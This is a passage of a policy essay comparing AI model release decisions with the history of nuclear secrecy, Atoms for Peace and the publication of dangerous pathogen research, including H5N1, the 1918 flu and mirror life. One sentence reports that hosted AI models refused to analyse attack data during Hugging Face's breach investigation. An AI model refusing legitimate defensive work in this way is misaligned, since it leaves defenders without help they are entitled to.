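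Published comparisons of AI models give a rough idea of substitute times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. An average wait of one year would mean a rate of 1, close to Commey's 0.95. But Commey also cites July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which leading open-weight models matched the computer-security performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag were adversaries' average wait, their rate would be between 1.7 and 3, and a one-year window with a deployment rate of 2.5 would succeed 45 to 58 percent of the time, down from 70 percent.

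Commey rightly doesn't treat the lag as a measurement of the rate. A thief could get a model much sooner than the lag suggests, while a group without enough hardware might still be waiting long after a comparable model becomes free to download. A model can also match another on a test without being an adequate substitute for it in a real attack.

The assumption of a constant chance also affects the result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes a process in which the developer with the most computing power reaches a new capability first, and those with smaller budgets reach it once more efficient training has lowered the cost enough. Their chance of catching up would be close to zero at first and rise later. If adversaries always took exactly the baseline average of 13 months, the one-year window would succeed about 92 percent of the time, even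 though neither side's average speed had changed.

The constant chance also requires each group to find its substitute independently. But when a company publishes a model's weights, adversaries and defenders can download them on the same day. If most substitutes arrive this way, the two groups' rates may differ little, and the outcome depends on how quickly each group can put the model to use.

Commey lists other quantities that nobody has measured but that a serious release decision would require, including how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, how many attackers would act only if a model were public, and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defense. For example, when Hugging Face investigated its break-in in July 2026, hosted models refused to analyze some of the attack data, so the company used an open-weight model on its own computers. One case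 doesn't show how often this happens or how much time defenders lose.

Laboratories could collect some of this evidence themselves by recording, for each recipient in a defender-first window, when they gave access, when the recipient shipped a tested repair and how many users had installed it by the public release. But they have little commercial reason to publish records showing that the window achieved nothing. As Commey points out, controlled access protects a laboratory's subscription income whether or not it gives anyone time to prepare.

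## The record of nuclear secrecy and nuclear sharing

In 1939 and 1940, physicists tried to keep their research on fission from Nazi Germany. After World War II, the US and other governments supplied reactors to countries around the world and sent inspectors to check that nobody used them to make bombs.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

A nuclear chain reaction keeps going if each atom that splits releases enough neutrons to split at least one more. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered that uranium could split. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the US and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists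 suspected that Szilard had taken out the patent for money, and they thought the chain reaction unworkable, which it was by the methods he then had in mind.

When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep related findings secret. Szilard recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* that Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and he by preparing for it.

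On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a team in Paris that might run the same experiments. Szilard said that American physicists might agree to stop publishing on the subject, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris that probably every nuclear laboratory was studying fission, but he didn't mention that anyone wanted secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

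Columbia's physicists had just found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed to delay publication, and Fermi agreed to follow the majority. On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in the US, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Recent proposals for AI laboratories also include vetted recipients and a dated record that protects the authors' credit.

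The plan came close to working. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group studying fission promised support. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined too. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through his office, so he could refer anyone else who took up the subject to Szilard's group. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but agreed to try.

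The French refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but came too late because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard answered that those results concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot-Curie then cabled that he had studied the question and would publish.

He had several reasons. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He also thought power stations were much closer than bombs, and his team might not raise the money to develop the stations unless it published first. He doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of American physics, though Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded him. Even if everyone cooperated, copies of the manuscripts would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely knew that fission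 mattered.

His French team wrongly assumed that scientists everywhere were working on the same question. Only Columbia was doing a similar experiment, and Columbia was willing to wait. The French refusal was enough to defeat the plan, as in the unilateralist's curse. Columbia soon gave up as well, partly because of another mistake. According to Szilard, Rabi concluded that the secret was out after discovering that a physicist in Illinois knew Columbia's results, but Szilard had told that physicist himself after getting a promise of silence.

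On April 22 the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the war office, and a physicist in Britain warned his government. Szilard feared Germany and wanted to protect Britain, and his plan would have alerted only Britain, provided that nobody leaked the manuscripts.

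After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German scientists stopped publishing on fission. The US was still neutral, and its government left the matter to the physicists. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a reactor made of uranium and graphite would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to delay publication. He then used the threat of publication to get the government's attention. Albert Einstein wrote that the paper would appear if the government had no interest in the work, and officials called a meeting.

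He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realizing it. But in June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first step of that route by two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission.

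Protests over the Berkeley paper, some from as far away as Britain, helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a system of review. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, whose committee decided by mail which ones to print. When he proposed the plan to the editors, he wrote that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. The government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, calls the arrangement purely voluntary and very successful, but also notes that most physicists soon joined the war effort and had almost nothing left to submit. While the German army was defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier.

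### Did a withheld measurement mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Candidates included graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which is scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and the figure was encouragingly low. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper, but the department head sided with Szilard.

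In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured a much higher absorption than Fermi had. The German program came to rely on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart therefore suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. In popular accounts, Bothe blundered, and American secrecy kept Germany from noticing.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, checked this story against German wartime reports and a computer simulation of Bothe's experiment. They found that both sides had used the same wrong figure for how carbon scatters neutrons, which made their absorption figures about a fifth too high. In this table of their results, a higher absorption figure means that the material captures more neutrons:

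| Material | Absorption as first reported (millibarns) | Corrected absorption (millibarns) | Impurities, expressed as boron (parts per million, corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German graphite, from Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American graphite made from purer coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American graphite made for the first reactor (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
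| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

The German graphite was worse than the American, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Bothe was wrong about pure carbon but right that the graphite he could get was impractical, since a reactor built from it would have had to be far larger than the first American one.

Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, the value the German physicist Werner Heisenberg had predicted from theory in 1939. Publication would have given the Germans a measurement to compare with Bothe's, but they found the explanation without it when another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported boron in the graphite in April 1941. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity and concluded that Germany could not, in practice, make purer carbon. The purest graphite comes from petroleum coke, and Germany's imports from the US had stopped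 in January 1940. Every kind of coke was so scarce that steelmakers couldn't get enough.

The Americans almost rejected graphite too. They were able to use it because of unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, hotter furnaces, and a wartime order that put the reactor ahead of a manufacturer's other customers. A small doubt remains, because a Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940. That might have been enough to correct Bothe's measurement, but the Americans wanted 250 tons for their reactor.

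Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion about Szilard's campaign as a whole, in a study that MIRI's *New report* summarizes. MIRI, an AI safety institute, commissioned the study to learn how people had handled an earlier dangerous technology. Grace judged that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project on average, but may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. In terms of Commey's model, withholding papers lowered Germany's chance of finding a substitute for the missing knowledge, but Germany lacked other things more than knowledge.

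### From voluntary secrecy to law

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the basic physics and the project's administration but said much less about the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Restricted Data* that this emphasis helped protect the technical secrets, according to Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues (2023) in *Roundtable Review 15-11*. The report was an early case of disclosure in tiers. Wellerstein also observes that releasing some information helped officials justify withholding the rest, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

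Soviet bomb designers read the Smyth Report and had documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them inside the American project. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the designers used this material to check and coordinate their own research, not as a blueprint. Even where they had full American details, they had to measure the properties of their own epoxies, washers and solder, because Soviet materials behaved differently.

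In 1946 Congress created the legal category "restricted data" for nuclear secrets. The government can apply it even to information that private citizens work out for themselves. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, preferred to concentrate on controlling materials. While Congress was working on the law, Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, reports Wellerstein's view that the category might never have existed without this leak.

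A difficult case tested the law in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's drawings of a hydrogen bomb. Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, had worked out roughly how the bomb is built without access to secret documents. He interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Teller, who had helped invent the design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. By suing, officials had signaled that the drawings were close to the truth, which made the lawsuit itself an attention hazard.

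Wellerstein doubts that secrecy has decided which countries get nuclear weapons. He thinks written information rarely explains why a country succeeded or failed at getting them, and that politics, cost, treaties, allies and sabotage explain more. Secrecy may still add time and expense, and so give diplomacy a chance to work, an argument he calls hard to prove but not crazy.

Wellerstein also explains why secrets pile up. The benefit of releasing any one technical fact is usually modest, while the worst case is that it helps a hostile state or a terrorist. An official who compares the two will put off the release for a few years, and the next official can reason the same way. The result is a vast store of secrets, most of them probably unimportant, which discourages citizens from debating nuclear policy. He thinks this helped the US stockpile grow as large as it did. When the government opened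 many of its files in the 1990s, it revealed that it had never announced about a fifth of its nuclear tests. It also admitted that researchers had carried out radiation experiments on patients without their informed consent.

### Sharing under inspection

In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, because he expected secrecy to cause an arms race. Neither did. In 1950 he appealed to the United Nations for an "open world," in which people and information would cross borders freely and each country could see what the others were doing. He thought countries would accept controls on weapons only if they could check on one another, though he did not propose publishing bomb designs.

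In March 1946, a US government committee completed a detailed plan, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal plan after the two officials who oversaw it. The committee reasoned that a promise to use a nuclear plant peacefully gave little assurance, because bombs and peaceful nuclear power depend on the same industry and the plant's owner could change its purpose later. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material, and license safer activities, such as research reactors, to individual countries. If a country then built its own enrichment plant, that alone would be a warning, and nobody would have to prove what the country intended. The US would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages as the authority took shape.

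This proposal was almost purely sharing with safeguards, but nobody tried it. The American delegate to the United Nations added penalties that no country could veto, and the Soviet Union rejected the revised version. Rindzevičiūtė thinks it very unlikely that the Soviet Union would have supported any international control so early.

The policy that governments did adopt gave recipients much more freedom. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace," under which the US would help other countries use civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, has two duties that are in tension. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Countries own their reactors, and the agency's inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. The Nonproliferation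 Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and guarantees their right to peaceful technology.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor, and the US had provided heavy water for it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. Because the International Atomic Energy Agency did not inspect that reactor, the test was a failure of sharing on trust rather than of inspection.

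Supplier countries reacted by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to agree on common export conditions. In 1978 the US began requiring customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The group adopted the same rule in 1992. The US rule came 25 years after Eisenhower's speech and the international one 39 years after it, and anyone who proposes to share a technology while building safeguards has to account for such delays.

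Inspection has also failed. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in the 1980s it acquired enrichment technology largely without other countries' knowledge. It was probably only a few years from building a crude weapon when the Gulf War ended the program.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

Researchers have also looked beyond India for a pattern across many countries. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, to provide other countries with civilian nuclear help. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010)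 responded in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research points to a narrower danger, the transfer of bomb designs or of technology for making bomb material.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, disputes the link for nuclear power. He recorded, for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, whether it had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue weapons in the following year. The numbers of programs in this table follow from his percentages:

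| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programs started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| One operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

The link between nuclear power and weapons programs depends on which reactors are counted. Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons program, but when reactors under construction are included, countries with reactors were more than twice as likely to start one. Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to attempt. Miller therefore ran nine statistical models with different measures and controls. None showed a statistically significant effect of nuclear power, and in seven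 it lowered the estimated odds of starting a weapons program. In one model that counted reactors under construction and controlled for wealth and industry, nuclear power raised the estimated odds by 40 percent, while industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

The data include only 15 programs, so one more in a country with a working reactor would have doubled that group's rate and put it above the other group's. Miller acknowledges that such small numbers make an effect hard to detect. The evidence on which programs succeed is also limited by small numbers. Of the countries that sought weapons after 1954, four of nine with a nuclear energy program got them (44 percent), compared with three of eight without one (38 percent). If North Korea counts as having had an energy program, the rates become 50 percent and about 29 percent.

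Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they counted different things. Fuhrmann included research reactors and training, and more than 20 countries in his data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller counted only power reactors. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, so his measure leaves out the most important help in the best-known case. Fuhrmann's finding also has a problem of cause and effect, because a government that already wants the option of a bomb has a reason to seek civilian agreements.

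Miller argues that the link between nuclear energy and weapons programs is weak because a country with an energy program is more likely to be caught seeking a bomb and has more to lose from sanctions. Officials feared from the beginning that reactors would spread bombs, so they watched the recipients closely and attached conditions to the fuel. In the 1970s the US wholly or partly stopped sales of the most sensitive equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or won tighter safeguards on them. Countries that avoided nuclear power could hide a weapons program more easily. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, partly because it expected one to begin with a large foreign reactor.

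If Miller is right, his figures come from sharing with restrictions attached, so they give no reason to expect the same record without them. Suppliers also tried to limit exports of the most dangerous technology, the plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, while exporting power reactors fairly freely.

### Where the comparison with AI and biology holds

The scientists' behavior is the part of the 1939 episode most relevant to AI. They wanted credit and funding, overestimated how many rivals were about to publish, and distrusted a pact whose other members they couldn't observe. AI developers face much the same pressures, with far more money at stake. The physicists overcame these pressures only after a war had begun, and they were a small community who mostly knew one another. An agreement among AI developers would have to cover more groups, some of them in rival states.

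Physical controls on nuclear material carry over badly to AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Producing that much takes specialized plants, and inspectors can weigh what comes out. Governments could therefore tolerate the Smyth Report and still guard the material. By contrast, Wellerstein says, the code of a computer virus is already the finished technology. An AI model's weights are closer to the virus than to a bomb design, because anyone with suitable computers can run them. A thief can also copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

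Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to bomb material. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of them, housed in buildings that are hard to hide, and governments can restrict their export. But people can copy a trained model without limit, whereas every bomb needs its own plutonium. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a limit that works this year may not work in three years. Nuclear controls have a milder version of this problem. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp, who found that a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges to enrich uranium, and that most countries that developed their own did so undetected.

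Biology falls between the two. Turning a genetic sequence into a working virus takes laboratory skill, much as turning a design into a bomb takes engineering, and the companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests. But a pathogen reproduces, so limiting how much is stolen provides very little protection.

Nuclear weapons also differ from software in the balance between offense and defense. A software maker who learns of a flaw can repair it, but knowing how to build a fission bomb gave nobody a way to stop one, and governments' main protection was to threaten retaliation. The nuclear record therefore provides little evidence about how much defenders can gain from early disclosure in fields where repairs exist.

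Civilian nuclear sharing worked as well as it did partly because customers kept needing their suppliers. When Miller wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programs, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. If a supplier became suspicious of a customer, it could stop deliveries. An AI company that keeps its model on its own computers has similar leverage, at least until customers can find an equally good model elsewhere. Publishing the weights gives up that leverage immediately, so Atoms for Peace is a better precedent for structured access than for open weights.

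## The record of publishing dangerous pathogen research

In 1974, biologists faced a problem like the physicists', and this time nearly everyone agreed to wait. Over the next fifty years, the power to decide passed from scientists to journals and their advisers, and then to the governments that fund the research.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different organisms. They feared that an ordinary bacterium carrying a toxin gene or tumor virus DNA might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Nobody knew how likely that was. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

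About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume the research. They matched the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work would need sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and a few experiments would have to wait. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the rules. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, required grant recipients to follow guidelines based on the plan.

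Few laboratories had the recombinant DNA technique, one funder could enforce the outcome in the US, and the scientists knew that a meeting would follow within months. Szilard had none of these advantages in 1939. But Asilomar is weak evidence about publication, because the scientists restricted experiments and left everyone free to publish. They also dealt only with accidents and set deliberate misuse aside.

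NIH began to loosen its guidelines within a few years. Recombinant DNA gave doctors human insulin in 1982 and a new hepatitis B vaccine in 1986, and nobody has traced an outbreak to the technique. That record would look the same whether the precautions worked or the danger was small from the start. The guidelines are still in force, but in August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape for low-risk research (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

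### The 1918 influenza virus

In October 2005 *Science* published an account of how a team led by Terrence Tumpey, of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. *Nature* published the virus's remaining genetic sequences the same week.

The journal's editors made the decision, but the US health secretary asked for a late review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that had first met a few months earlier. Its members voted unanimously for publication because they thought the research would help scientists prepare for future pandemics. Tumpey's team added a note saying that this was the purpose of the work. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said afterward that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it.

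He could have done so, because the board only gives advice. A 1985 presidential directive says that if the US government wants to control the results of federally funded basic research, it should classify them, and nobody had classified these results.

### H5N1 and the advice to redact

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams finished experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both teams made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

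The US government asked its advisory board to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. It had never before recommended withholding part of a paper. The members pointed out that H5N1 had killed nearly 60 percent of people with confirmed infections, so a version that spread easily might cause a catastrophe. Critics replied that doctors had probably missed many mild cases, which would make the true death rate lower.

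The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but no such system existed. In *Dual Use Research*, a post for the Federation of American Scientists, one of the organization's biosecurity interns asked who would choose the "responsible scientists" and by what criteria, since a clean record and a position at a famous university don't prove that someone is trustworthy. The intern also warned that being on the list might affect a scientist's chances of getting a grant or a job.

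Redaction also raised more practical difficulties. Countries where H5N1 was circulating had supplied virus samples to the rest of the world and expected to share in the results, but US officials might hesitate to send them the details. Redaction could also have made it illegal to share the details abroad without a license, because US export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish but may cover details they agree to withhold.

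In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause in experiments of this kind. They wanted time to explain the benefits and to let governments discuss the risks. The pause lasted a year. Unlike the 1974 pause, it began after the contested experiments were complete.

### The reversal

In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered a small group of flu experts and officials in Geneva. They concluded that publishing the papers in full after a delay would do more good than publishing them in part, because nobody could set up a workable system for sharing the details quickly.

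The US board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the main contents of Fouchier's. The majority said the revised papers didn't appear to contain information that would immediately enable someone to cause harm, and the findings might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain. Fouchier had also made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus.

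One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter to NIH that the organizers had chosen speakers who favored publication. He also dismissed the members' secret intelligence briefing as incomplete, and people who did not attend it cannot judge how much it mattered.

Kawaoka's paper appeared in May and Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government regarded Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and granted him a license before the paper appeared.

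If each member had held a veto, the six dissenters could have kept the details of Fouchier's paper out of print. Reviewers had something close to a veto in a later study of how DNA suppliers screen orders. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience said that the most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the team removed material until every reviewer was satisfied.

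Timing also mattered, because governments tried to design a system of vetted access under pressure, after the papers were written. Many people had already seen drafts or heard Fouchier present his results at a conference, so a leak was quite likely whatever the board advised. The board might have voted differently if a system with an agreed list of recipients and the legal permissions had already been in place.

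In 2013 a team at California's state health department reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't reliably stop. The team published the discovery but withheld the genetic sequence until a treatment was available, a nearly pure example of sharing with safeguards. Federal scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had protected people from a smaller danger than the team thought, and it had made the team's mistake harder for outsiders to find.

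### From papers to experiments

After 2012 the US government focused on deciding which experiments to fund. This avoids the problem of drafts that have already circulated, but officials must judge experiments before anyone has seen the results.

| Date | US action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | First oversight policy | Agencies reviewed their funding of seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
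| October 2014 | Funding pause | No new money for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread among mammals |
| December 2017 | End of the pause | A health department panel would review the riskiest proposals before funding |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | One system for both kinds of review, due to start a year later |
| May 2025 | Executive order | Funding suspended for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and a new policy ordered |
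| July 2026 | New policy | Federal funding prohibited for such research |

The 2014 pause followed several accidents in government laboratories that summer. CDC workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Since skilled institutions had made such mistakes, an altered flu virus might escape from one of them.

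Experts disagreed enormously about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of this work in one high-containment laboratory carried a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. Using a range of possible death tolls, they calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that in his own laboratory, an accidental infection that spread to other people would happen less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower probability is about three million times as high as his. They used the accident record of US laboratories in general, while Fouchier counted the full benefit of the extra precautions in his own.

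The review that replaced the pause didn't satisfy its critics. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, and that NIH kept funding gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause. NIH officials have denied that this research met the definition used for the pause. A rule that depends on a definition can lead to such disputes, particularly when the agency that funds the work also interprets the rule.

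The government rescinded the 2024 policy soon after introducing it, as Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) note in a study of how biosafety practitioners judged it. President Trump signed the executive order on May 5, 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order left it unclear whether the old distinctions between kinds of risky research would survive. It gave officials 120 days to write a replacement, but they took more than 14 months.

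### The rules in late 2026

The policy the United States Government issued on July 20, 2026 bans research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include changing which species an agent can infect and reviving an extinct agent. Earlier policies applied to lists of named pathogens, but this one covers any biological agent.

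Research that merely might produce such an outcome can go ahead after review. The scientist and an institutional committee assess the risks and write a plan to prevent a dangerous result. A single national board then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency. The board may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared free of such risk. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that violates these rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

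The policy leaves publication decisions mostly to journals. It suggests that editors consider a stricter review for such papers, and a scientist's safety plan may include warning a journal before submitting one. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But the policy still sets up no system for giving an unexpected dangerous result to vetted defenders, which is what was missing in 2012.

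Many scientists object that the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research have vague boundaries. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, as saying that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The 40 projects suspended since 2025 give her worry some support, because about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

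ASM, the main US society of microbiologists, said that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In September the research organization RAND urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for what counts as dangerous, in *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a critic of gain-of-function work since the H5N1 dispute, supports the policy's breadth. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he calls it excellent that officials will review uncertain cases individually, since no list can anticipate everything biologists might do.

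NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that the suspended projects remain on hold until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the national board exists. The policy set a mid-October deadline for the board. One passage implies a mid-November deadline for the guidance, and another implies mid-January 2027. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, though an institution that takes any federal life-sciences funding must monitor it. The government says it needs new legislation to stop all such work.

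### A warning about mirror life

In all these cases, scientists already had a dangerous result or could have produced one soon. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024) warned of an organism that nobody can yet make.

Many of the molecules in living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins use almost only left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Immune defenses often work by recognizing a molecule's shape, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It would have less to eat, since most nutrients would have the wrong handedness, but the 38 scientists argued that a sufficiently hardy one might still spread and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.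 They recommended against creating one without strong evidence that it would be safe.

Some members of the group had spent years working toward a mirror organism, as two of them recall in Think Global Health. They expected somebody could build one in 10 to 30 years. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the group also published a 299-page technical report based mostly on existing experiments and established biology, and this analysis changed the minds of members who had once thought mirror organisms a worthwhile goal.

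The warning might have been an attention hazard, since it could have pointed would-be attackers to mirror organisms. That danger was small for the time being, because biologists had discussed mirror organisms in public for years and, in Commey's terms, an attacker's chance of building one soon was close to zero. Meanwhile, governments and funders gained perhaps a decade to prepare. The balance of risk and benefit would be much worse if a competent laboratory could do the work within a year.

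The group then invited criticism. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a notice on the website Astrobiology, lists meetings in Manchester, Singapore and elsewhere for scientists to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the danger. Mirror life was also on the agenda in February 2025, when scientists returned to Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the first conference. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the US government listed the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, among the work it won't fund. Supplier countries took far longer to tighten their export conditions for nuclear technology, but they had an industry to protect.

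Mirror molecules can't reproduce by themselves, and they could make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down. But research on them could also bring a whole mirror cell closer. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports near-universal agreement that nobody should make a mirror organism, but says preventing it is proving difficult. Scientists still disagree about how far short of a living cell the research should stop, and Huxiu reports a split over whether governments should impose a ban now. The Straits Times article proposes international rules, limits on work aimed at mirror life, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

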